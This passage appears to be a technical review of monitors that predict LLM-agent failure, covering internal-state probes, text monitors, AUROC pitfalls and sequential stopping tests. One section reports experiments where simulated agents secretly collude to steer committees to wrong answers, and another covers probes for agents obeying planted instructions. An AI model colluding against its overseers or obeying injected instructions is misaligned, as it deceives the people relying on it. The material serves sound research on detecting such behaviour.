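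Ruan and colleagues tested whether the internal states were necessary by replacing the probe with a score based only on behaviour and leaving the rest of their stopping procedure unchanged. The behaviour score used the average probability of the tokens in the current action, the same average over earlier rounds, the lengths of the action and the history, and the number of earlier rounds in which the environment returned an error. At a target of keeping 95% of good runs, the probe saved 41.6% of tokens for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, while the behaviour score saved 9.9%. For Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, the savings were 42.2% and 24.8%. Adding the behaviour features to the probe did not help.

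The behaviour score is a weak baseline, though, because it counts errors and measures lengths but cannot detect whether the agent has put the wrong item in the basket. The experiment shows that internal states outperform a few simple summaries of a run. It does not show whether they would outperform a monitor that reads the text.

*Goal-Drift Probes*, from ICML 2026, reports a much higher AUROC for a narrower prediction. Its probes used the internal states of a Qwen2.5-7B agent doing simulated household tasks in ALFWorld to predict failure three steps ahead, with an AUROC of 0.989. Failed runs tend to be longer, so a probe could do well just by detecting how many steps had passed. However, AUROC was still at least 0.939 after the researchers removed all linear traces of the step number from the internal states. On two new collections of runs, AUROC fell to between 0.88 and 0.91, which is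 a better guide to performance in use. Ruan and colleagues' early-round probe reached 0.815 with a similar model in the same environment, but it predicted eventual failure from much earlier in the run.

A probe's performance can fall much further when conditions change. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the model's success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained a probe on these runs to recognise the steps shortly before a failure, and it reached an AUROC of 0.972. When they shifted the camera image instead, without retraining the probe, its AUROC fell to 0.689.

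Even the 0.972 is less impressive than it looks, because training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The figure also compares steps within failed runs, so it measures how well the probe detects when a failing run is about to fail, not how well it predicts which runs will fail. The probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per undisturbed run when the threshold was set at the 95th percentile of scores on undisturbed images. Some of those warnings may have been justified, since 43 of 100 undisturbed runs failed, but halting at the first warning would stop many runs that would have succeeded.

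### Commitment is not correctness

Internal states can also show that an agent has settled on a course, but this doesn't mean the course is right. Mehta and Datta ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for documents, and measured how similar the internal states at step 4 were across runs of the same question. When the states were more similar, the number of steps tended to vary less between runs (a correlation of −0.35).

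Similarity between internal states did not separate right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.903 on questions the agent usually got right and 0.932 on questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that was not statistically significant. The retrieved documents also explained much of the link between similarity and consistency. Runs that retrieved the same documents had similar states and behaved similarly, and the correlation nearly disappeared once Mehta and Datta controlled for the retrieved text. A monitor that treated similar states as a reason to let a run continue would therefore allow runs in which the agent was confidently wrong.

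Mehta and Datta also failed to predict correctness directly. Linear probes on single runs had AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.56, about what guessing would give. They attribute this to correctness depending mostly on the question. Only 13 of the 100 questions had both right and wrong runs, so the probes had few examples of the same question answered both correctly and incorrectly. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that Ruan and colleagues' AUROCs will carry over to other agents and tasks.

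### Signals that need no internal access

Operators who cannot access the internal states can use other signals. Token probabilities are the closest substitute because they come from the model's last layer, and some serving software reports them. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that run on a laptop. The monitor uses the ten least probable tokens from each step, the length of each step, and the overlap between neighbouring steps, which is high when an agent repeats itself. A set of small decision trees turns these features into a score.

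AgentStop had an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.7 in the early steps when it monitored a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model answering questions from the web or fixing software. It cut wasted energy by 15% to 20% while losing less than 5% of successes. The waste figure includes the energy spent on good runs that the monitor stopped, so it already accounts for some of the harm of stopping them. No run in the coding tests succeeded after step 60, so Pham and colleagues ignored later steps, where a simple step limit would have worked as well.

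AgentStop did no better than guessing with Qwen3-1.7B. Ruan and colleagues' probes worked well on the same small model, though on different tasks. Their behaviour score, which relied partly on token probabilities, did badly on that model in WebShop. A small model's token probabilities may be a poor predictor of whether it will succeed, even when its internal states predict this better.

Confidence partway through a long run can be misleading with larger models too. *Last Step Matters* (2026) finds that agents often abandon one line of search and start another, so low confidence in the middle does not mean the run will fail. Confidence clearly separated successful runs from failed ones only near the end. The paper recommends checking confidence when the run finishes and retrying if it is low, which gives up the savings from stopping early.

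Monitors that read the text of a run have more information to use. PrefixGuard turns each step into a record of the action, the tool, its arguments and the result, and represents the record by the words it contains. A small recurrent network then updates the score, carrying a running summary from one step to the next. On four benchmarks, with thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, PrefixGuard caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs. Older methods for detecting anomalies in logs sometimes caught as many, but only just before the run ended. Huang and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large general-purpose model, to judge a sample of partial runs without training it for the task. It ranked them far less accurately than PrefixGuard did, and using it this way requires a model call at every step. Nobody has yet compared PrefixGuard with Ruan and colleagues' probes on the same runs.

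The simplest approach is to ask the agent. *BAGEN* replays each recorded partial run to the model that produced it and asks how much more budget the task will need, or whether finishing has become impossible. The five models it tested were too optimistic. On failed runs, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and most of their warnings came in the last fifth of the run. They also raised false alarms on successful runs, at rates ranging from 2.2% of checks for Claude Opus 4.7 to 6.6% for GPT-5.2 Instant. Because these rates are per check, the share of successful runs halted at some point could be higher.

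Fine-tuning on examples raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy at judging feasibility in a box-pushing puzzle from 25.5% to about 90%. But the improvement was largely specific to the task. Models trained on one task and tested on another earned only 17% to 36% of the reward they had earned on the first.

### The information ceiling

Gao's point that internal states hold no information about the outcome beyond the text can be stated exactly. Let O be all the text the model has processed, A the internal state computed from it, and Y the outcome. The model computes A from O by a fixed calculation, A = f(O), so

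I(Y; A | O) = 0.

Here I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning A reduces uncertainty about Y when O is already known. It is zero because O completely determines A. Any stopping rule h(A) based on internal states can therefore be written as a rule based on text, h(f(O)), so the best possible reader of the text would do at least as well as the best possible probe.

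Real monitors fall far short of the best possible reader. The function f involves billions of calculations that a small text classifier cannot reproduce, but the agent's model has already done them, so a probe can use the result with little extra computation. The ceiling also applies only to a monitor that sees everything the model saw. If the operator's logs leave out the standing instructions or the model's private reasoning, internal states can contain information that is missing from the logged text.

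Gao compared probes with text monitors on four prediction problems to test how much probes add. For the first problem in the table below, the text monitor was a simple word-based classifier. For the other three, it also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. The detection rates are for thresholds meant to allow 5% false alarms.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC, text | AUROC, internal states | Caught, text | Caught, internal states |
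|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.940 | 0.945 | 38% | 50% |
| Whether the model will refuse a request | 0.907 | 0.942 | 62% | 71% |
| Whether an agent will obey planted instructions | 0.786 | 0.803 | 5% | 5% |
| Whether a web agent's run will go wrong | 0.850 | 0.874 | – | – |

Internal states clearly helped on the two problems that involve single requests. On the two that involve agents, adding them to the text monitor brought no improvement that Gao could distinguish from chance, and there was too little web-agent data to set a threshold. Both agent tests were small and used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, so they don't rule out a benefit. For agents, the better-supported argument for probes is that they need less compute, since the text monitor needed a second language model twice the size of the agent's.

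The ceiling also limits how early any monitor can distinguish one attempt at a task from another. Eight runs of the same TextCraft task begin with the same prompt, so before the agent's first action they have the same internal states and get the same score, even if four will succeed and four will fail. The runs diverge only when the model, which picks its tokens partly at random, writes something different.

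## Checking that the score reads the run and not the task

A score can look accurate without using any information about the run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe an agent that attempted two programming tasks from Django, a widely used web framework, ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other only once. Suppose a predictor ignores what the agent does and gives every run its task's failure rate as a score, 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one. Pairing each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful runs gives 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the failed run comes from the hard task and the successful run from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. Another 18 pairs are ties between runs of the same task, and the predictor ranks the remaining pair incorrectly. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 0.90. Within each task, every pair is a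 tie, so the AUROC is 0.50.

A monitor that halted every run scoring above 0.5 would stop all ten attempts at the hard task, including the one that would have succeeded, and would let the single failing attempt at the easy task run to the end.

### What pooled AUROC measures

Most papers on failure prediction report pooled AUROC, which compares every failed run with every successful one, whatever the task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues call one agent's attempts at one task a unit, and split pooled AUROC into two parts:

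A_pooled = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross.

A_within is within-task AUROC, A_cross is the AUROC for pairs from different units, and w is the share of pairs that come from the same unit. If unit u has Pᵤ failed runs and Nᵤ successful ones,

w = Σ PᵤNᵤ / (Σ Pᵤ × Σ Nᵤ).

In the Django example, w is 18%. It shrinks as the number of tasks grows, because the runs of each new task form pairs with the runs of all the others. In a collection of 500 tasks with ten attempts each, w was 0.068%. If a monitor for those tasks went from guessing to perfect within every task, but ranked runs from different tasks as before, its pooled AUROC would rise by about 0.0003. A monitor that really detects failing runs would also rank many pairs from different tasks correctly, so a high pooled AUROC doesn't show whether the score depends on the run or only on the task.

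Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used public collections of recorded runs in which agents had attempted the same tasks repeatedly.

| Collection | Agents | Runs | Tasks | Units with both outcomes | Same-unit share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, coding | Three Llama-3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 22.0% | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench, coding | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 27.6% | 0.003% |
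| LiveClawBench, assistant work in ten domains | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 21.9% | 0.009% |
| Latent Programming Horizons, coding | Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 40.6% | 0.068% |
| Latent Programming Horizons, coding | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,000 | 500 | 34.8% | – |

The share of cross-unit pairs is above 99.93% wherever the table gives it. A score based only on how often the same agent failed its other attempts at the task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.974 on SWE-rebench. Reported AUROCs for published predictors that use data from the run itself are typically 0.85 to 0.94.

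An operator facing a new task has no such history, but cruder information about difficulty can also produce a high pooled AUROC. On LiveClawBench, the benchmark's own difficulty tiers and subject labels gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826. Predictors that used data from the runs reached only 0.732 to 0.752 pooled, and 0.498 to 0.542 within task. Choosing by pooled AUROC would therefore favor the tiers and labels, which contain no information about the run.

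### How much the run itself reveals

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a predictor on text and behaviour from the SWE-agent runs, such as message lengths, error words and repeated actions. Its within-task AUROC started near chance and rose slowly.

| Check after turn | Runs still going | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
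| 10 | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

On SWE-rebench, where the agent was a much stronger model, within-task AUROC did not rise. It stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from turn 2 to turn 20, while pooled AUROC was about 0.67.

Linear probes on internal states did no better. The Latent Programming Horizons runs come from open models, so the researchers could replay them and record the states. They fitted probes at four layers after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10. Within-task AUROC averaged 0.509 for the Qwen model and 0.513 for Laguna. Only one combination of layer and turn stood out from chance, with an AUROC of 0.551.

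The probes could find information when it was present. They identified the code repository the agent was working on almost perfectly and estimated length very accurately. But on the Laguna runs, three simple measures of length had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at all four checks, even though those measures were useless for comparing runs of the same task.

The Laguna sample was large enough to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, but it could have missed a weaker signal of around 0.53. The evidence on internal states comes from only two models, both working on software problems. To save memory, the researchers left out Laguna runs longer than 16,000 tokens, which reduced the number of tasks with both outcomes from 203 to 142. The Laguna result therefore provides little evidence about very long runs.

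Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC tended to fall as capability rose (a correlation of −0.66), from 0.832 for the weakest model to 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Stronger agents may fail in less obvious ways. The models also differ in other respects, so capability may not be the cause, but the same pattern appeared among the Llama models. If it holds, a monitor validated on one agent could stop working when the operator upgrades to a stronger one.

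### The same result in mathematical reasoning

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, had already found this problem in models doing mathematics without tools. Earlier work had reported that a probe could predict from the first four tokens of an answer whether it would be correct. Bulut rebuilt that probe using 128 problems with 256 recorded answers each, and got a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the published 0.84. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers to test, the same probe's AUROC was 0.496, and it remained indistinguishable from chance at all ten points he checked, up to token 512.

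The pooled figure also fell quickly, to about 0.55 by token 32. Bulut attributes this to the first few internal states still containing information about the problem, including its difficulty, which fades as the model writes. A probe that works best at the very start of a run is therefore suspect, because that is when the run has had the least time to go wrong.

Bulut also tried to help the probe by subtracting each problem's average internal state before training, so that it could not use differences between problems. Within-problem AUROC was still 0.490 at token 4 but reached 0.556 at token 32. Most of the signal came from three problems that the model rarely got wrong. In two of these, the wrong answers were four to six times shorter than the right ones because the model had answered without reasoning. A small minority of failures are therefore visible almost immediately.

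Confidence scores follow the same pattern. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) measured how far a model's preferred token was ahead of its second choice. This score had an AUROC of 0.801 on pairs of answers to different questions and 0.583 on pairs of answers to the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799 because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions.

### Can the strong early results survive?

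These findings cast doubt on, but don't refute, the early AUROC of 0.86 that Ruan and colleagues reported for their crafting agent. They used small models, whose failures may be easier to detect, and simpler tasks than repairing software. They did not report within-task AUROC, but it could be calculated without new runs because their recordings contain several attempts at each task.

A probe can recognise that an unfamiliar task is hard, so testing it on tasks outside its training set does not show that its score reflects the run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested a released monitor called EarlyEval on tasks it had not seen in training. Before the agent had taken any action, the monitor's pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72. Its within-task AUROC was exactly 0.500, because attempts at the same task had not yet diverged.

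Some experiments have too few attempts per task to show whether the score reflects the run or the task. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) predicted correctness from the first fifth of an answer with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.88 on questions that were not in the training data. But it had only three answers per question, and for most questions all three were right or all three were wrong.

Training on pairs of runs from the same task is a more promising remedy, because the predictor can't use task difficulty to tell them apart. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a predictor this way on the SWE-agent runs, within-task AUROC rose to 0.526 after one turn and 0.547 after five. Waiting longer also helps. Wang and colleagues included same-task pairs in their training and allowed no alarms in the first 20 steps, which may be why their monitor could save tokens on software tasks.

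*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that successful and failed runs of the same task can be told apart. The researchers recorded 50 attempts per task by each of three models, on customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis, and kept only tasks where some runs succeeded and others failed. A text encoder turned each action and each response from the environment into a list of numbers. Given about 33 labelled runs of a task, their model, Precog-RM, predicted the outcomes of the remaining runs with an average within-task AUROC of 0.78 to 0.95.

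Those figures are for complete runs, though, and the monitor needs labelled examples of the same task it is monitoring. From these it can learn what success looks like on that task, such as which records the agent has to change. An operator who runs the same job every night could collect such examples, but they wouldn't be available to someone fixing a new bug.

Gill and colleagues also trained a version for partial runs, which could end a run early by predicting success or failure. With the confidence threshold at 90%, it ended 45% of customer-service runs early, predicted the outcome of those correctly 84% of the time, and saved 20% of all steps. On function calling, it ended 37% of runs early, with 90% accuracy and a 16% saving. On medical diagnosis, its predictions were close to chance. Accuracy is harder to interpret than AUROC because on a task where 80% of runs fail, a monitor that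 always predicts failure is right 80% of the time. Still, these results make it unlikely that useful information appears only at the end of a run.

Run length is another possible explanation to test. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, scored customer-service runs by how far the agent's internal states strayed from those in successful runs. The AUROC was 0.787 for complete runs, but 0.679 after they removed the effect of transcript length. Counting steps, which requires no access to the model, gave 0.716. These figures are pooled across tasks, so they may also reflect differences in task difficulty.

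Run length is also unreliable. In the same experiment, failed runs were longer than successful ones on airline tasks but slightly shorter on retail tasks, so a rule learned from one would mislead on the other. Length may also be a weak predictor within a single problem. *ReasonOps* (2026) found that reasoning-trace length predicted correctness with a within-problem AUROC of only 0.551.

### Difficulty is a reason not to start

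Even when a task is likely to fail, it matters whether the monitor's prediction comes from the task or from the run because, under the break-even rule, the chance of success needed to justify going on is normally highest before the run begins. If a full run costs $2 and a success is worth $20, the required chance is 10% at the start and 6% once the agent has spent 80 cents.

A task with an 8% chance of success is therefore not worth starting, but if the agent has already spent those 80 cents and the chance is still 8%, it should finish. A score that reflects only difficulty cannot justify stopping a run that was worth starting, unless finishing turns out to cost more than expected. Such a score can identify a hopeless task that the operator started by mistake, but a prediction made from the prompt would identify it before the run and save the whole cost.

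Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared the two uses by replaying recorded runs under fixed token budgets and counting how many different tasks the agent solved. One policy took the tasks in turn. Another, which they call allocation, favoured tasks with a high estimated chance of success per token. Its initial estimates came from a different model's results on the same tasks and were updated after each attempt. With 2 million tokens, the Qwen model solved 162 tasks under allocation and 53 when the tasks were taken in turn.

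Stopping runs early did not improve on allocation alone. On the Laguna runs, allocation with a monitor that checked after five turns solved on average 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks than allocation alone, differences small enough to be chance. The monitor without allocation solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than allocation alone, and no more than taking tasks in turn.

When simulated monitors were added to allocation, they needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 before stopping helped. They needed 0.90 to 1.00 if they made more of their mistakes on hard tasks.

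These thresholds are for an operator who wants to solve as many tasks as possible on a limited budget and is free to skip some. An operator who has to attempt every task cannot use allocation and would compare stopping with finishing instead. The replay also favored allocation by using each task's average token use, which an operator would have to estimate. Because nobody stopped a live agent, the replay could not show how people or agents would respond to a stop.

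### Two ways to make late checks look better

Researchers often place checks at a fraction of the run, such as a quarter of the way through. A live monitor cannot do this, because the length of the run isn't known until it ends. Placing checks this way also causes look-ahead leakage, because the position of the check depends on how long the run will last. A quarter of a 40-turn run is ten turns, while a quarter of a 12-turn run is three. A predictor given ten turns can therefore infer that the run will be long, and in many collections long runs tend to fail.

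Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the effect by rebuilding Automata, a published monitor that summarises a run as a sequence of activities. Its AUROC on SWE-agent runs was 0.630 a quarter of the way through, but 0.566 at a fixed turn with about the same number of turns available. The run's final length alone gave 0.614. Placing checks at fixed turns, fixed token counts, or a fraction of a step limit shared by every run avoids leaking the run's length. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* repeated its test after exactly 64 tokens, and its AUROCs stayed between 0.80 and 0.88, so leaked length does not explain its result.

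Checking at fixed turns leaves a different problem, survivor selection. Fewer than half of the SWE-agent runs still going after turn 2 were still going after turn 20. The rest had finished, so the later AUROC is computed from a different set of runs, possibly on different tasks. It could rise even if the monitor's score were no more informative about any particular run.

To test this, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues took the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns and scored the same runs at each early check. Within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the improvement was not caused by shorter runs dropping out. A fixed group is useful for comparing checks, but it gives the wrong estimate of how the first check will perform in use, because a live monitor also scores runs that end before the tenth turn.

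### Probes that read the instruction instead of the decision

Probes for harm can have a similar flaw. A harmful instruction changes an agent's internal states whether or not the agent intends to obey, so a probe that appears to detect the decision to obey may be detecting only the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* with simulated committees of three to eight agents, which discussed a question for four rounds and then voted. Some agents received a secret instruction to steer the committee towards the wrong answer.

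Earlier experiments had reported near-perfect detection of colluding agents, but in those experiments every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction with a note saying they had declined, and these agents went on to refuse. The published type of probe could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A new probe, trained with refusers among the honest examples, separated them perfectly. But when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text and scored the same public messages again, the new probe's AUROC fell to 0.61. Part of that drop may come from the input being unfamiliar to the probe. With other models and in a code-review task, the AUROC after removal was between 0.75 and 0.80.

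Comparing agents that receive the same instructions but make different choices is equivalent to comparing runs of the same task. Mohsin and Rahman told some agents that they could choose whether to collude, then trained a probe to distinguish those that did from those that refused. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 on new scenarios. When tested on the original colluders and refusers with the instruction removed, it still reached 0.73, so internal states do contain some information about the decision. However, it is a weak monitor, since the best version caught 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

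A probe that detects instructions can be useful when an attacker has hidden them in a web page or file that the operator never sees. But halting on that evidence alone would also halt agents that were about to refuse the instructions, so a detection is a better reason to escalate than to halt.

The committees also provide a clear case of look-ahead leakage. A rule that flagged any vote for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 when scored after the vote. It detected nothing before the vote, so it could not have triggered a halt in time to prevent anything.

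### A checking procedure

1. Have the same agent attempt each task several times. Only tasks with both outcomes count towards within-task AUROC. If the agent succeeds with probability q, the chance of seeing both outcomes in r attempts is 1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ. For a task it solves 90% of the time, that is 34% with four attempts and 65% with ten.
2. Place the checks at fixed step numbers, and score every run with a probe trained only on other tasks. To compare two checks, use the runs that reach both.
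3. At each check, calculate AUROC separately for each task, then average the results, weighting each task by its number of pairs. Estimate the margin of error by resampling whole tasks, because attempts at the same task are not independent.
4. Compare the probe with the number of steps so far and with the task's failure rate. When calculating pooled AUROC, leave each run's own outcome out of that rate. Within a task, use the same rate for every run. As Bulut points out, leaving out the run's own outcome there ranks every pair backwards, because a failed run has one fewer failure among its companions than a successful run has.
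5. Shuffle the outcomes among the runs of each task many times and recalculate. If the real within-task AUROC falls inside the range this produces, the probe has shown no ability to tell one attempt from another.
6. For a harm probe, include agents that received the harmful instruction and refused it, and take the score before the harmful action.
7. If within-task AUROC is close to 0.5, use the score to choose which tasks to attempt. If it is clearly higher, replay the stopping rule against a policy that spends the same number of tokens but skips the hardest tasks.

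## Repeated checks and sequential tests

Even a score that can tell good attempts at a task from bad ones will halt too many good runs if the monitor applies the same threshold at every check. Suppose each check wrongly flags a share a of good runs, and the checks make their mistakes independently. A good run gets through k checks with probability (1 − a)ᵏ, so the false-stop rate for the whole run is

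1 − (1 − a)ᵏ.

With twenty checks at 5% each, this gives the 64% that Gao calculated.

In a clinical trial, errors accumulate more slowly than across independent checks because each analysis includes all the data from the earlier ones. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how often a trial of a useless treatment would pass the usual 5% test at least once. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* and Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (2003) both reproduce their results. The table compares these results with the figures for independent checks.

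| Number of checks at 5% each | Independent checks | Accumulating data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 14.2% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 24.8% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 37.4% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 53.0% |

The correlation between looks explains the difference. If one look uses i units of data and a later one uses j, the correlation between their results is √(i/j) (DeMets and Lan, 1994, *Interim Analysis*). With equally spaced looks, the ninth and tenth have a correlation of 0.95, so the tenth seldom produces an error that the ninth did not. But the error rate keeps rising. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who keeps applying an ordinary significance test as data accumulate is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if there is no real effect.

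Successive probe scores also draw on overlapping text, since each prompt usually contains the earlier ones. In a simple model, each check repeats the previous result with probability r and otherwise gives a fresh one. Over twenty checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of wrongly stopping the agent is 64% when r is 0, 41% when r is 0.5, 14% when r is 0.9, and 5% when every check repeats the first.

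Real probes probably fall within this range, although checks that each rejected different good runs would do even worse. An operator can't use the trial figures because they assume that each look adds new data to a running total. A probe's score may instead jump at one step and drop back at the next.

Trials usually deal with the problem by setting a stricter limit in advance for each look. A sequential test instead combines the results of all checks so far into one measure of evidence, and its error rates apply to the whole run.

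### Wald's test

Abraham Wald devised the best-known sequential test during the Second World War, after Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis had struggled with the problem and described it to him. The US National Defense Research Committee wanted to keep the method from the enemy, so Wald set it out in a restricted report in September 1943. He published it in 1945 as *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

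The test compares two hypotheses, in this case that the run is good and that it is failing. After t checks with results x₁ to xₜ, the likelihood ratio is

Lₜ = Pr(x₁, …, xₜ | failing) / Pr(x₁, …, xₜ | good).

A ratio of 4 means these results are four times as common among failing runs as among good ones. If the checks are independent within each group, Lₜ is the product of the ratios for the individual checks.

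Let α be the false-stop rate the operator will accept, and β the share of failing runs the operator is willing to miss. After each check, Wald's test does one of three things:

- It halts the run if Lₜ is at least (1 − β)/α.
- It accepts the run as good and stops checking if Lₜ is at most β/(1 − α).
- Otherwise it waits for another check.

The boundaries follow from a short argument in *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes. Call the upper boundary B, and take all the sequences of results that end by reaching it. Each of them is at least B times as likely in a failing run as in a good one. Adding up their probabilities, the share of failing runs that the test halts must be at least B times the share of good runs that it halts. Those shares are 1 − β and α, so

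1 − β ≥ Bα, which means α ≤ (1 − β)/B.

Applying the same reasoning to the lower boundary A gives β ≤ A(1 − α). Treating both inequalities as equalities and solving for A and B gives Wald's boundaries.

They are approximate because the ratio usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it. An operator who targets an α of 5% and a β of 20% could get a false-stop rate as high as 6.25%. The two inequalities together mean that the error rates cannot both exceed their targets, so if the false-stop rate is above 5%, the miss rate must be below 20%.

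Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates as low as this test's needs fewer observations on average. This holds both when the run is good and when it is failing, so another such test can't reach a decision sooner on average in one case, even by taking longer in the other.

The proof assumes that results are independent, that they follow the same distribution at every check, and that the two hypotheses specify those distributions completely. Agent runs violate all three assumptions because successive scores depend on each other, a probe may be more accurate at step 30 than at step 3, and runs fail in many different ways. Runs also often end on their own before the test reaches a decision.

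Even under ideal conditions, the amount of data a sequential test saves depends on the error rates. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, compared Wald's test with a test that uses a fixed amount of data, assuming that evidence accumulates smoothly. When the two error rates are equal, Wald's test needs between 36% and 75% less data on average, and 51% less when both are 5%. When they are unequal, the saving can almost disappear under the hypothesis that Wald's test takes longer to decide. With α at 5% and β at 20%, their formulas give a saving of 38% for failing runs and 57% for good ones.

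### A worked example

Suppose each check flags 40% of failing runs and 20% of good ones, independently of the other checks. A flag multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.40/0.20, or 2. A check with no flag multiplies it by 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. With α at 5% and β at 20%, the upper boundary is 0.80/0.05, or 16, and the lower boundary is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21.

Four straight flags take the ratio to exactly 16, so the monitor halts the run. Clear checks are weaker evidence. Five in a row leave the ratio at 0.24, and a sixth takes it to 0.18, below the lower boundary. Most runs have a mixture of both, as in this one:

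| Check | Result | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | flag | 2.0 |
| 2 | clear | 1.5 |
| 3 | flag | 3.0 |
| 4 | flag | 6.0 |
| 5 | clear | 4.5 |
| 6 | flag | 9.0 |
| 7 | flag | 18.0, halt |

By Wald's identity, the average number of checks before a decision equals the average logarithm of the final ratio divided by the average change in the logarithm per check. For a failing run, the change per check averages 0.4 × ln 2 + 0.6 × ln 0.75 = 0.105. The final logarithm averages about 0.8 × ln 16 + 0.2 × ln 0.21 = 1.91, ignoring jumps past the boundaries. The test therefore takes an average of about 18 checks on failing runs, and the same calculation gives about 15 on good ones. A test with a fixed number of checks would need 35 to achieve the same error rates.

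A ratio of 16 does not mean the run is 16 times as likely to fail as to succeed, because that also depends on how many runs fail in the first place. By Bayes' rule,

odds of failure now = odds of failure at the start × Lₜ.

If 30% of runs fail, the starting odds of failure are 0.43, and a likelihood ratio of 16 raises them to 6.9, an 87% chance of failure. That is too low for a futility stop, since the break-even rule requires 94% under the values assumed earlier. The ratio would have to reach about 37, which takes six straight flags instead of four. An operator therefore has to check separately how many good runs the monitor halts and whether each stop is worth making.

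The lower boundary is less useful for agents than it was in factories or laboratories. Accepting a batch of shells as sound ends the testing and saves shells, but accepting a run as good saves only the compute for further checks, which is close to zero for a probe. The monitor would also miss anything that went wrong afterwards. An operator using a probe might as well keep checking until the run ends. The upper boundary then has to be higher, because some good runs that the test would have accepted will now be checked for long enough to reach 16. Ville's inequality shows how far to raise it.

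### When every check repeats the same signal

The 5% false-stop rate in the example depends on the checks being independent. Suppose instead that the probe detects a fixed property of the run, so every check gives the same answer. A monitor that still multiplies by 2 for each flag will reach 16 at the fourth check on every run flagged at the first. It will halt 20% of good runs, four times the intended rate.

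The correct likelihood ratio counts the repeated signal once. It stays at 2 from the first flag to the twentieth because the later flags contain no new information, so a correct test would never halt these runs. At a starting failure rate of 30%, a flagged run has a 46% chance of failing, but the monitor calculates 87% after four checks.

Task difficulty is this kind of repeated signal. A probe that detects only that the task is hard will give high scores at repeated checks, and a monitor that multiplies the ratios will count each one as further evidence that this attempt is failing. A probe with a high pooled AUROC and a within-task AUROC near 0.5 could easily produce a ratio in the hundreds without providing any information about the attempt itself.

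Partial repetition also does a lot of damage. To account for it, each new factor has to be conditional on the earlier results:

Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ × Pr(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, failing) / Pr(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, good).

Suppose each check copies the previous result half the time. After one flag, the next check flags 70% of failing runs and 60% of good ones, so a second flag multiplies the ratio by 1.17 instead of 2. Reaching a ratio of 16 then takes fifteen straight flags instead of four. A monitor built for independent checks would still halt after four. With copying, 4.3% of good runs start with four straight flags, compared with 0.16% without it, so most of the 5% allowance is used up by the fourth check.

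A well-calibrated probability at each check would not solve the problem either. Sadhuka and colleagues tested a rule that halted a run as soon as its estimated chance of success fell below a chosen level. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, they set that level at 40% and aimed to halt no more than 40% of good runs. With the raw estimates, the rule halted 60% of them, and recalibrating the estimates did not keep the rate within the target. Calibration means that runs with an estimated 40% chance of success succeed 40% of the time. It does not limit how many good runs will fall below 40% at some point.

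### Evidence that is valid whenever the monitor stops

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes sequential evidence in terms of betting. A gambler starts with $1 and, at each check, bets that the run is failing. If the run is good, the bets are fair at best, so the gambler cannot expect to make a profit. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the run is not good.

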